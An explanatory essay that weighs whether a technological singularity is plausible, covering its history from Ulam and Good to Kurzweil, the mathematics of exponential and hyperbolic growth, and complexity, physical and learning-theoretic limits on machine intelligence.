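# Is the technological singularity realistic, and would it replace people or augment them?

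## What the singularity is supposed to be

The technological singularity is a proposed point in the future at which artificial intelligence (AI) improves so fast that it far surpasses human intelligence. It would come about through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems and each gain in ability brings the next one sooner. The result would be superintelligence, a system far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. Mathematicians sketched the idea in the 1950s, and researchers still disagree about whether it could happen.

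### Where the idea came from

The earliest known use of the word "singularity" in this context is in *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. In one sentence, Ulam describes a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". He wrote that this acceleration seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The sentence doesn't mention thinking machines, and it comes directly after a remark by von Neumann that humanity might one day lose interest in science. Ulam was paraphrasing the conversation, so it isn't clear which of the two men chose the word "singularity".

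Predictions about thinking machines arose separately. In 1951, Alan Turing expected that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The British statistician I. J. Good added the idea of machines designing better machines. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, the text of a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) supposed that somebody designs a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, and sets it to designing a better one. At that point, he wrote, an "explosion" will clearly occur. He expected the change to be abrupt because he thought a mechanical brain would be of little use until it came near some critical size. He guessed that developing a useful one would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half.

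The most widely quoted version comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Some later quotations drop that condition. He thought it more likely than not that one would be built in the twentieth century.

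Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to the loop in which minds create greater minds. His *Technological Singularity* (1993) reads Ulam's sentence as a comment on ordinary progress and insists that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Vinge argued that once minds greater than ours drive progress, it will go much faster and will include creating still greater minds on a still shorter time scale. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The abstract of the conference version, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), adds that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended".

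The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil then popularized the idea in his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Walsh (2016) reports in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that Kurzweil extrapolated from trends in technology and put the date at around 2045.

### One word for three things

These writers described more than one kind of event. Good described runaway self-improvement. The philosopher David Chalmers does too in *The Singularity*, which defines a singularity as a rapid rise to superintelligence "as each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent systems in turn".

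Ulam's sentence describes a future that nobody can predict. Vinge's singularity includes both this unpredictability and runaway self-improvement by machines. He called it a point at which we must discard our old models, and he reported that science-fiction writers, whose job is working out what technology may bring, felt "an opaque wall across the future". But a large enough war would make the future unpredictable without any machine improving itself, and runaway self-improvement could in principle follow a curve drawn in advance. Kurzweil's method assumes such curves. A post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, separates this reliance on smooth, predictable trends from two other schools of thought about the singularity, the unpredictable "event horizon" and the intelligence explosion. Someone who trusts the curves can still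 be ignorant about daily life in 2050, but cannot consistently claim that nothing about the period can be forecast.

People also use "singularity" to mean only the arrival of digital minds at the human level. Engineers might train such a mind from data, or copy a particular brain and run the copy on a computer (whole-brain emulation). A million copies of a program as capable as one competent engineer would change any economy, even if none of them could make itself smarter. Vinge had little doubt that if machines can equal us, people could construct more intelligent ones "shortly thereafter". That prediction needs an argument, which is easy to overlook when the same word covers both events.

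Arguments about the limits of computation and learning bear mainly on runaway self-improvement, and "singularity" without further qualification is best kept for that.

### Superintelligence does not imply a singularity

In 2016 Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected machines to reach superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years, and said that many of his colleagues did too. But he did not expect runaway growth in machine intelligence. He thought people might have to "painfully" program much of the superhuman ability themselves.

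Superintelligence could arrive without a singularity, because superintelligence is a level of ability, the singularity is a matter of pace, and a high level can be reached slowly. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine. Even if he is right, it does not follow that the new machine will be better by a worthwhile margin, or that it will arrive sooner than its predecessor did. For example, if each generation of machines were 10 per cent more capable than the one before and took twice as long to design, every machine would still design a better successor, as Good says. Yet ten generations would take 1,023 times as long as the first one took, and ability would rise only about 2.6-fold. If the series began at a superhuman level, the world would have self-improving superintelligence without an intelligence explosion.

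So the dispute is about how much each generation of machines gains and how long it takes. Walsh gives several reasons to expect the gains to shrink or become harder to get. Even without those reasons, the phrase "could design even better machines" does not specify either quantity.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its increase is proportional to its current size, which makes its doubling time constant. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a bank account that earns 1 per cent a year and so doubles about every 70 years. Exponential growth is common and need not be fast. The number of transistors on a chip grew exponentially for decades without being called a singularity.

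Exponential growth also never reaches infinity. The function 2^t, which doubles each time t rises by one, is finite at every t. Mathematicians reserve the word "singularity" for more extreme behavior, and Walsh gives 1/(1−t) as an example. This function grows hyperbolically. As t rises toward 1, the denominator approaches zero and the value exceeds every bound.

| t | 2^t | 1/(1−t) |
|---|---|---|
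| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.68 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1.87 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | no finite value |

The two functions differ in how strongly their size feeds back into their growth. 2^t grows at a rate proportional to its size, while 1/(1−t) grows at a rate equal to the square of its size, so doubling its size quadruples its growth rate. Starting at t = 0, 1/(1−t) takes half a unit of time to double, then a quarter, then an eighth.

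Halving times like these let infinitely many steps fit into a finite period. Suppose the first generation of AI designers needs one unit of time, perhaps two years, to produce a successor that works twice as fast. The successor does the same amount of design work in half a unit, and its own successor in a quarter. The total time is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on. If the sum is S, everything after the first term is half of S, so S = 1 + S/2, which gives S = 2. However many generations one counts, they all finish before two units, or four years, have passed. Speed after T units of time follows the curve 1/(1−T/2), which is Walsh's hyperbola stretched to twice its width.

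An explosion in the strict sense requires the generation times to shrink quickly enough, and self-improvement alone doesn't guarantee that. If successive generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on units of time, each is shorter than the last, but the total time has no limit, and it takes 12,367 generations to get past ten units. If ability doubles with every generation, it grows faster than any exponential but is still finite at every date.

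No physical process will complete infinitely many design cycles. Felten wrote in his post that a literal singularity would need doubling times that fall to zero, and that he knew of no theoretical basis for expecting one. He also claimed that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially over time. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that the growth rate of the human population had risen over long stretches of history from about 0.001 per cent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1. These are round numbers from a blog comment, but they imply that the doubling time fell from some 70,000 years to about 70. Christiano agreed that the rise must end somewhere, but argued that most people would call it a singularity if growth rates went up very much before then.

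He seems to be right that infinity doesn't matter here. In the halving series, 20 generations multiply speed about a millionfold, and by then all but a tiny fraction of the two units has passed. If the process stopped there, its designers would still be about a million times faster than when they began. The practical question is how many quick steps happen before something stops them. Walsh's own definition requires only exponential growth in a measure of intelligence that "quickly" exceeds the human level by orders of magnitude, and it depends mostly on the word "quickly".

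Whether growth is exponential also depends on the scale. If a machine scores 1, 2, 4, 8 in successive years, its growth is exponential, but the base-2 logarithms of those scores are 0, 1, 2, 3, which is linear growth. Walsh raises this as a quibble and then assumes that some reasonable scale exists. The quibble has some force because intelligence, unlike length or energy, has no natural unit. Hyperbolic growth still reaches infinity on a logarithmic scale, since the logarithm of 1/(1−t) also goes to infinity at t = 1, but it can't do so on a scale that runs from 0 to 100 per cent. Claims about pace mean more when they refer to something countable, such as the hours a system needs for a given piece of research.

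Speed is an imperfect measure of intelligence. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind that runs very fast, from a "strong" kind that thinks better. He doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight.

### What more computing power buys

Many objections to the singularity concern intractable problems, which stay hard however fast the computer is. The time and memory needed to solve them grow explosively as the problem gets larger. A problem is tractable if the time and memory needed grow moderately, which in practice means no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

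Comparing every item in a list of n items with every other takes roughly n² steps. Finding the best selection from the list by testing every possible one takes 2^n steps, because each item is either in or out, so every additional item doubles the number of selections. In a million steps, a computer can compare all pairs in a list of 1,000 items, or test all selections from a list of about 20.

A computer a million times more powerful could perform a trillion steps. The list for pairwise comparison could then have a million items, 1,000 times as many as before, but the list for testing selections could have only about 40, or 20 more than before. If power doubled every year, the list for testing selections would grow by one item a year.

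In this sense, as Walsh puts it, exponential improvements are "no match for computational complexity". But the example assumes a brute-force search, and a cleverer method may not need to test every selection. It also assumes that only the exact best answer will do. The arithmetic doesn't show how far these assumptions hold for the problems that matter to an intelligence explosion, above all designing better AI.

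### Two questions that come apart

One question about the singularity is whether limits on what anybody can compute, learn or design in reasonable time rule it out or only delay it. Another is how it would affect people. Advances that people direct might extend human abilities while people still do or direct the work (augmentation), or they might put machines into roles people held (replacement).

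Good's 1959 lecture combines the intelligence explosion and the replacement of people in one sentence: the explosion occurs, machines take over all the problems of science and technology, and people no longer need to work. But a machine that does a job as well as a person, for less money, can take the job without ever improving itself. Walsh had doubts about runaway self-improvement but still expected AI to have a large impact on work. Vinge listed the automation of higher and higher-level jobs among the symptoms that would come before the singularity, so those jobs could disappear even if the singularity never came.

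An intelligence explosion would not necessarily mean that people are replaced. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, and two of them enhance people, through closer links with computers or biological improvement of the intellect. The most he felt able to hope for was that humans might become their own successors. Good thought the outcome might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

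## Whether computationally hard problems put a ceiling on machine intelligence

Some problems are intractable, and others have no general method of solution. If most uses of intelligence required solving problems like these, a machine could be far more intelligent than any person and still achieve little more, and an intelligence explosion would stall early. Several critics of the singularity have argued along these lines. Their arguments rely on theorems, so their strength depends on exactly what those theorems cover.

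### What makes a problem hard

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip that visits each of a set of cities once. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ tours. Checking that a given tour is shorter than 5,000 kilometres is much easier than finding the shortest one, because a computer only has to add up the distances. The problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. So is 3-SAT, where the task is to set variables to true or false so that they meet a list of conditions, each of the form "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". A fast method that always worked for either problem would yield fast methods for every problem with quickly checkable solutions. Nobody has found one, and most experts think none exists. That conjecture is written P ≠ NP, where P is the set of problems that computers can solve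 quickly and NP is the set whose solutions they can check quickly.

A huge number of possible answers doesn't by itself make a problem hard. In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method that finds the best routes through small groups of cities and extends them to larger groups, so it never has to list complete tours. It takes about 400 million steps for 20 cities, but the work slightly more than doubles with every added city, so the method soon becomes impractical.

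Undecidable problems are worse, because no method gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. The standard example, which goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936, is determining whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a program H could always determine this correctly. Then somebody could write a program D that takes any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when it runs on its own text. D runs for ever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if H's answer is "runs for ever". When D runs on its own text, H's answer is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

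These results concern methods that must give an exact answer for every possible input. Typical inputs can be much easier than the worst case. Quicksort, a common way of sorting a list, can take about n² steps for n items. That is a trillion steps for a million items, but a typical list of that length takes 20 or 30 million. Finding a nearly optimal answer may also take far less computation than finding the best one. For cities on a flat map, tractable methods can guarantee a tour within any chosen percentage of the shortest. But if the distances can be arbitrary numbers, guaranteeing a tour even within a hundred times the shortest is NP-hard.

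### Walsh's argument and Yampolskiy's reply

Walsh argued that even exponentially improving computers can't keep up with methods whose running time grows faster than exponentially. One such method is finding the shortest route through a set of cities by testing every possible tour. Going from 20 cities to 21 multiplies the number of tours by 20, so a computer that doubles in power every year would need more than four years of improvement to handle the extra city in the same time. At 1,000 cities, adding one more would take about ten years of improvement. He added that no amount of growth in computing power makes an undecidable problem decidable.

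Walsh conceded that much of complexity theory is about the worst case, and that AI mostly relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work. But he thought that heuristics have limits too, and that even a superhuman intelligence will fail to solve some classes of problems well, even approximately. If P ≠ NP, one such class is the travelling salesman problem with arbitrary distances, for which no efficient algorithm can guarantee a good approximate solution. Walsh didn't show that designing better AI belongs to such a class, or that most of what a powerful machine might do in the world does.

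Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, replied in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) that a system can be superintelligent without solving undecidable problems, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. That much seems right. He then says that most limits from computational complexity affect only current models of computation, and that switching to quantum computing or "hypercomputation" avoids them. He credits this point to Walsh, who had said only that the limits apply unless we use machines beyond the traditional models.

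Quantum computers would not avoid the limits. Lov Grover's general quantum search method, published in 1996, finds the right item among N possibilities in about √N steps. Searching all 2^n selections from a list of n items therefore takes about 2^(n/2) steps, so a trillion steps are enough for a list of 80 items, compared with 40 on an ordinary computer. The growth is still exponential, and theorists have proved that no quantum method does substantially better if it can only test candidates. Quantum computers offer much larger gains on some problems with special structure, such as factoring large numbers, but most experts don't think factoring is NP-hard. Undecidable problems stay undecidable, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one if it has enough time. The technology is also immature. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, the theoretical computer scientist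 Scott Aaronson regards the advantage of quantum machines on some tasks as established, but he places scalable error-correcting machines in the future and calls their usefulness an open question.

A hypercomputer would compute things that no ordinary computer can, for example by carrying out infinitely many steps in a finite time. Nobody knows how to build one. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on AI beyond the human level, describes a widely accepted conjecture that an ordinary computer could simulate every physical process that uses finite resources, and mentions Roger Penrose as a dissenter. If the conjecture is true, hypercomputers are impossible.

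Yampolskiy was more cautious in an earlier paper, which his reply quotes. Assuming that P ≠ NP, he concluded that some classes of problems will always remain only approximately solvable, and that any improvement will come from more hardware, not higher intelligence. The first conclusion fits the theory, but the second doesn't follow, because a better heuristic can improve an approximate answer on the same hardware.

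### The argument in eight steps

Walsh left open how one gets from hard problems to weak AI. The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, fills in the steps, working from sceptics such as Ramez Naam, whose separate claim is that minds themselves get harder to design as they get better. In outline, the argument runs:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or harder.
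2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the tasks are small.
3. So the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than other agents can.
4. Solving slightly larger ones brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. So an AI that became the best agent would have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has only small consequences, so do all AIs together.
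8. So AI will have only small long-term consequences.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but rejects the premises. The travelling salesman problem is a good test of the claims that most tasks are NP-hard and that agents can solve such tasks only when they are small. Researchers have found the provably shortest tour of a set of 85,900 cities, for which the number of possible tours has more than 386,000 digits. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that is within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest, so a perfect tour would save at most about 474 metres in every 1,000 kilometres. This can be established without knowing the shortest tour. A program can solve a looser version of the problem, which leaves out some of the rules for a valid tour, and the answer is never longer than the shortest real tour. The difference between that answer and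 the length of the tour researchers found is therefore the most that a perfect tour could save.

Computers also do well on other supposedly hopeless problems. Gwern quotes a 2012 paper on automated planning, in which planning tasks are translated into true-or-false formulas like those of 3-SAT. On one task, the program took 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, to find a plan from a formula with nearly 20 million variables and 70 million conditions. The theoretical result that Go is very hard applies to boards of ever larger size. People play on a board of 19 by 19 lines, where machines have long been far better than the best human players.

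Theorem proving is also on Gwern's list of hard tasks. No method can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof, but that doesn't prevent anyone from proving particular ones. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in November 2026 two organisations that maintain tools for computer-checked proofs certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI system Claude, and the checked version has 17 million lines of code.

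Sometimes an agent can also replace a hard problem with an easier one. A warehouse robot that has trouble recognising its location can read barcodes on the floor. Gwern gives the example of the US National Security Agency. Edward Snowden's leaks showed that the agency rarely has to break strong encryption mathematically, because it can intercept a computer in the post and bug it, or get the key with a subpoena.

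Encryption also shows that the replies don't fully answer the argument. Good encryption relies on problems that people have chosen to be hard on average, and as far as anyone knows, there is no heuristic for guessing a random key. The record tours and plans are all successes, so they can't show how many of the problems that matter are equally manageable. The objection to the premise that most tasks are NP-hard is that the label doesn't settle whether a given task is feasible, so each task has to be examined individually.

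### A hardness assumption that AI appears to have overturned

Gwern also notes that some barriers rest on unproven conjectures, which could turn out to be false. One of these, the exponential time hypothesis, apparently did in October 2026. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables, for some fixed c greater than zero. Hundreds of results about other problems depend on this hypothesis. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved it, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). The running time of the new methods has an exponent proportional to n log log n/√(log n), which grows slightly more slowly than n.

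OpenAI's proof comes with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT, who had long doubted the hypothesis in public, are helping to organise an independent review. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reported that the review had not reached a verdict as of 7 November.

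Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm will not help anyone solve real problems faster. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that even an improved version would overtake the best older methods only for formulas with about 2^(8.6 billion) variables, and that no method of the same general design could do so below about 2^6000 variables. The observable universe has about 2^265 atoms. The paper is a preprint by a single author who wrote it with Claude's help, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but they could be wrong by an enormous factor and the method would still be unusable.

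The theory also needs only small repairs. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to a weaker assumption from 1990, the satisfiability hypothesis. It implies that no method can bring the exponent for 3-SAT down to n^0.99, or to any other fixed power of n below 1. They show that many of the old results survive under this assumption with very slightly smaller exponents. Experts had relied for 25 years on what now looks like a false belief about the limits of computation, which supports Gwern's warning about conjectures. But correcting it has moved the limit by far too little to make a practical difference on any computer, so an AI could escape Walsh's argument this way only if a much larger error were found.

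### What a better problem-solver gains

A limit on the problems that all agents can solve does not imply that the differences between agents are small. Gwern quotes Aaronson, who argues that if P ≠ NP, this limits all ordinary digital computation, and plausibly human brains as well, so "it says nothing about the differences, or lack thereof, between humans and machines". Aaronson adds that to defeat humanity, machines would need only better imperfect heuristics than the ones people got from evolution, not the ability to solve every NP problem quickly.

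His point does not establish how large the gap is. If human heuristics were already close to the best possible, machines would have little room to do better, but the evidence from board games suggests they are far from it. Gwern cites one estimate that choosing a strong program's recommended move 55 per cent of the time is a good result for a top chess grandmaster, and another that professional Go players lose about 1.2 percentage points of their chance of winning with each move. Games are a special case, with fixed rules and a clear score, but before strong programs existed, few people would have guessed that the best human players made so many mistakes.

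Gwern also objects that complexity theory leaves out constant factors, which are differences in speed that don't depend on the size of the problem. Better code and specialised chips can make a program thousands of times faster, and an agent can acquire more computers. A millionfold gain in speed lets a program handle far more items if it only has to compare pairs of them, but adds very little to the size of a brute-force search it can complete. On problems that require such a search, an agent whose only advantage is computing power is indeed only slightly ahead.

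A small advantage can bring a large reward where agents compete. A horse can take the prize by a fraction of a second, and a shipping company with a profit margin of only a few per cent gains a great deal by cutting the last 1 or 2 per cent of waste from its planning. But the record tours also support the sceptics. When existing software is already within 0.05 per cent of the best possible route, a superintelligence planning the same route could save at most 0.05 per cent. Larger gains would have to come from problems that people still solve badly.

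Gwern's broader evidence comes from animal brains. A mouse has 71 million neurons, 284 times as many as a fly's roughly 250,000, but few people would call it 284 times as clever. A human has 86 billion, 113 times as many as a cat's 760 million. Each added neuron seems to contribute less intelligence than the one before, yet humans went to the moon and drove many other species to extinction. Nobody has a scale for comparing the intelligence of a fly and a mouse, so this is more of an illustration than a measurement. It does show that diminishing returns to computing power are compatible with enormous consequences.

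Small advantages also accumulate. If a project's result is the product of how well each of its 20 stages goes, an agent that does 5 per cent better at every stage gets about 2.65 times the result. Gwern's example is a match between the 2016 version of the chess program Komodo and Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Their ratings, 3358 and 2882, imply an expected score of 0.94 per game for the program. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time. The premise that slightly greater rewards have small long-term consequences is true only where the rewards don't build on each other.

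The claim that many AIs together matter little if each matters little is probably the weakest in the list, because a million copies of an ordinary mind would matter a great deal. Gwern's example is whole-brain emulations that are no better at hard problems than the people they were copied from.

Gwern says that any one of these objections destroys the argument. The argument does fail if any of its steps fails, though its conclusion could still be true for some other reason. The objections leave the critics with a narrower claim than they hoped for, but still an important one. Some problems will remain out of reach of any intelligence, because they are undecidable or because their hard cases have no structure that a heuristic could use. And where brute force is the best known method, more computing power helps very little. An intelligence explosion that consisted only of faster hardware would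 run into this limit repeatedly, so it would need better methods as well.

### How far physics lets computers go

Physics also sets limits on computation that don't depend on any conjecture about hard problems. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Hans Bremermann argued in the 1960s that a system of mass m can process at most mc²/h bits per second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. In 2000 Seth Lloyd derived a similar limit of 4mc²/h elementary operations per second. The Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, operates far below these limits, carrying out roughly 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second on 700 watts.

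| Limit | What physics allows | Nvidia H100 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit | 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per arithmetic operation | about 2 × 10⁸ |
| Bremermann | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram | about 10¹⁵ operations per second | about 10³⁵ |
| Lloyd | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second per kilogram | about 10¹⁵ operations per second | about 5 × 10³⁵ |

The last two gaps assume that the chip and its board weigh about a kilogram. A few more kilograms, or a chip from 2026, would make no visible difference. These two limits are so remote because a computer could reach them only by using all the energy in its mass, which nobody knows how to do.

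Landauer's limit is much nearer than the table suggests. An arithmetic operation on such a chip involves a few thousand elementary logic steps, so the real gap is a factor of something like 10⁵, or about 17 doublings. Walsh quotes a historical trend of computations per joule doubling every 19 months. If that pace continued, conventional chips would reach the limit in under 30 years. However, the limit applies only to erasing information, and a computer that worked reversibly would erase almost nothing, so in principle it could avoid most of this energy use.

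Walsh saw no reason to think that human intelligence is close to whatever limits exist, or that it is far below them. Yampolskiy answered that the limits may be too far away to affect anything we would notice. The numbers on raw speed support Yampolskiy's view. They also show that a machine with finite energy cannot perform infinitely many steps in a finite time, which rules out one kind of hypercomputer and a literally infinite singularity.

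But an enormous increase in speed can bring only a small increase in ability. Suppose a computer has a year to test every possible selection of items from a list, and it tests one selection per operation. At the H100's speed, it could finish a list of 74 items. At Lloyd's limit, which is about 5 × 10³⁵ times as fast, it could finish a list of 193.

### Limits on intelligence itself

Genewein and colleagues list physics, complexity theory and logic among the limits that would apply to any superintelligence. Logic is a limit because some problems are undecidable and because Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. The other limits have more to do with acting in the world. Experiments that nobody can simulate accurately have to be run in real time, and this applies to much of biology and economics. Building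 things takes time, energy and materials, and some logically possible arrangements of matter can't be made. Measurements have finite precision and knowledge is incomplete, which limits prediction and control.

The DeepMind group acknowledges that the table doesn't help much with concrete forecasts, such as whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the climate of 1800. They note, much as Walsh did, that complexity limits often describe the worst case, and that approximate solutions often perform well with far less computing than the worst case would require. They think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts large groups of AI systems working together.

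Intelligence also has a theoretical maximum under one proposed measure. Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg, two of the paper's authors, proposed scoring an agent by its average reward across all environments that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler ones. No agent can score higher than AIXI, a mathematical agent that Hutter devised. AIXI starts with all these environments as hypotheses about the world and gives simpler ones more weight. It updates the weights after each observation, then picks the action with the highest expected long-term reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so real machines can only approach its score from below. According to the paper, brute-force approximations would need very rapidly growing amounts of computing for steady gains in score.

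Machines can reach the ceiling on some narrower abilities. Yampolskiy gives the example of checkers, for which researchers have worked out perfect play. No program can play better than that, though a faster computer could play the same perfect game in less time. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) draws this distinction between speed and intelligence, and also asks whether intelligence is bounded. Hutter imagined digital minds in a simulated world that runs faster and faster. In Genewein and colleagues' summary, the only change these minds might notice as they approached the singularity is that the physical world outside was slowing down.

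We can't tell from a maximum score how far below it people are, or how much of that gap a machine could close with reasonable resources. Genewein and colleagues suspect that diminishing returns, or hard limits on the growth of computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, would determine the level machines reach.

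## The claimed proof that human-like AI cannot be learned from data

Most current AI comes from machine learning, in which engineers have a program find rules that fit many examples instead of writing the rules themselves. If this method could never reach the human level, an intelligence explosion would have to start from some other kind of AI. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove mathematically that machine learning cannot reach that level in any realistic amount of time.

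The six authors accept, at least for the sake of argument, that human thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that a program that behaves like a person exists in principle. But they deny that anyone can find one by learning from data in less than an astronomical amount of time. They mainly dispute the claim that AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can handle as wide a range of problems as a person can) is inevitable and near.

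### What Dr. Ingenia has to do

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under much better conditions than real engineers do. Ingenia can keep collecting examples of human behaviour, each consisting of a situation and something a person did in it. The examples contain no errors or irrelevant detail, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The reasoning is that if the task is too hard even under these conditions, it must be harder still with text scraped from the internet.

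A situation s is a string of n zeros and ones, so n measures how complicated situations can be. A behaviour b is another such string, of fixed length. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that a person might show in situation s. The examples come from a probability distribution D, which determines how often each pair of situation and behaviour occurs. Van Rooij and colleagues call the resulting problem AI-by-Learning. Given a way of sampling from D and a number K, Ingenia has to find a program no longer than K for an algorithm A that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

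Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is how often A, in situations drawn from D, does something a person might have done. The fraction on the right is how often a behaviour picked at random would be human-like. If there are ten possible behaviours and two of them are human-like, the fraction is 20 per cent. δ(n) and ε(n) can be tiny, but for some fixed d each must be at least 1/n^d once n is large. With d = 2 and n = 1,000, that minimum is one in a million. Ingenia could then succeed with a method that, once in a million attempts, produces a program that is human-like 20.0001 per cent of the time.

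K is the computer memory available for the program. The programming language must be able to express at least simple neural networks or something comparable, and it may exclude programs that run slowly. Any difficulty therefore lies in finding the program, not in running it.

### The proof

Theorists often prove that a problem is hard by a reduction, which shows that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for another problem that they already know to be hard. Van Rooij and colleagues start from a hard problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Its examples are strings of n bits, each with a label that is 0 or 1, and they come from some distribution. The solver receives a number k and a promise that one of two things is true:

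- Some fast program of size at most k predicts the label correctly every time.
- No program of size at most k, fast or slow, is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

If c is 1/2, the second case allows an advantage over coin-tossing of 1 in 1,024 for strings of 100 bits, and of 1 in 2^100 for strings of 10,000 bits. The solver only has to say which case holds, but a perfect program may exist without anybody being able to find it. A proof that Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022 implies that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, even though one is perfect prediction and the other is almost pure guesswork.

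Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Somebody could apply it to Perfect-vs-Chance by treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, so that random guessing is right half the time. They would run the method many times, test each resulting program on fresh examples and keep the best. Say one run in 100 produces a program that is right 51 per cent of the time. Then 500 runs have a better than 99 per cent chance of producing at least one such program, and a million fresh examples are more than enough to distinguish 51 per cent from 50.

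If the best program clearly beats chance, the first case holds. If it doesn't, the second case almost certainly holds, because otherwise the method would have found a better program. If a fast method for AI-by-Learning existed, this whole procedure would be fast, which would contradict Hirahara's result, so no such method can exist. This result, named the Ingenia theorem, depends on a stronger version of the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which also covers methods that use random choices.

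### What the authors conclude about AI

Van Rooij and colleagues infer that AGI is not inevitable in the foreseeable future, and that any system engineers build in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call such systems "decoys", which look human-like until somebody tests them rigorously. They apply this conclusion to single abilities too, such as language and reasoning, because people can use each in an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that building a mind in pieces wouldn't help, because if engineers could quickly learn the pieces and quickly put them together, they would have a fast method for the whole.

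Some of these claims go too far even if the theorem does apply to human behaviour. An NP-hard problem can still be manageable at sizes that matter, as the record travelling salesman tours show. The authors also write that AI will remain "wrong in exponentially many situations" however much it improves, but such a system could still be right nearly all the time. 100 bits can describe about 10³⁰ different situations, so a system that failed in one in a million would fail in about 10²⁴ of them.

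The theorem requires an AI to do only slightly better than chance, averaged over the situations that come up, and current chatbots seem to meet that standard. Random typing almost never produces a plausible answer to a question, while chatbots routinely produce one. Even if the tests used to judge chatbots are too lenient, as defenders of the proof would argue, random typing still fails them.

### One distribution or all of them

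In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out a more basic problem: the letter D stands for two different things. In the definition of AI-by-Learning, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, it is whatever distribution an instance of Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, and the original paper's appendix requires the learning method to work "regardless of the distribution". A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on the strings and labels in such an instance, in which case the reduction is invalid.

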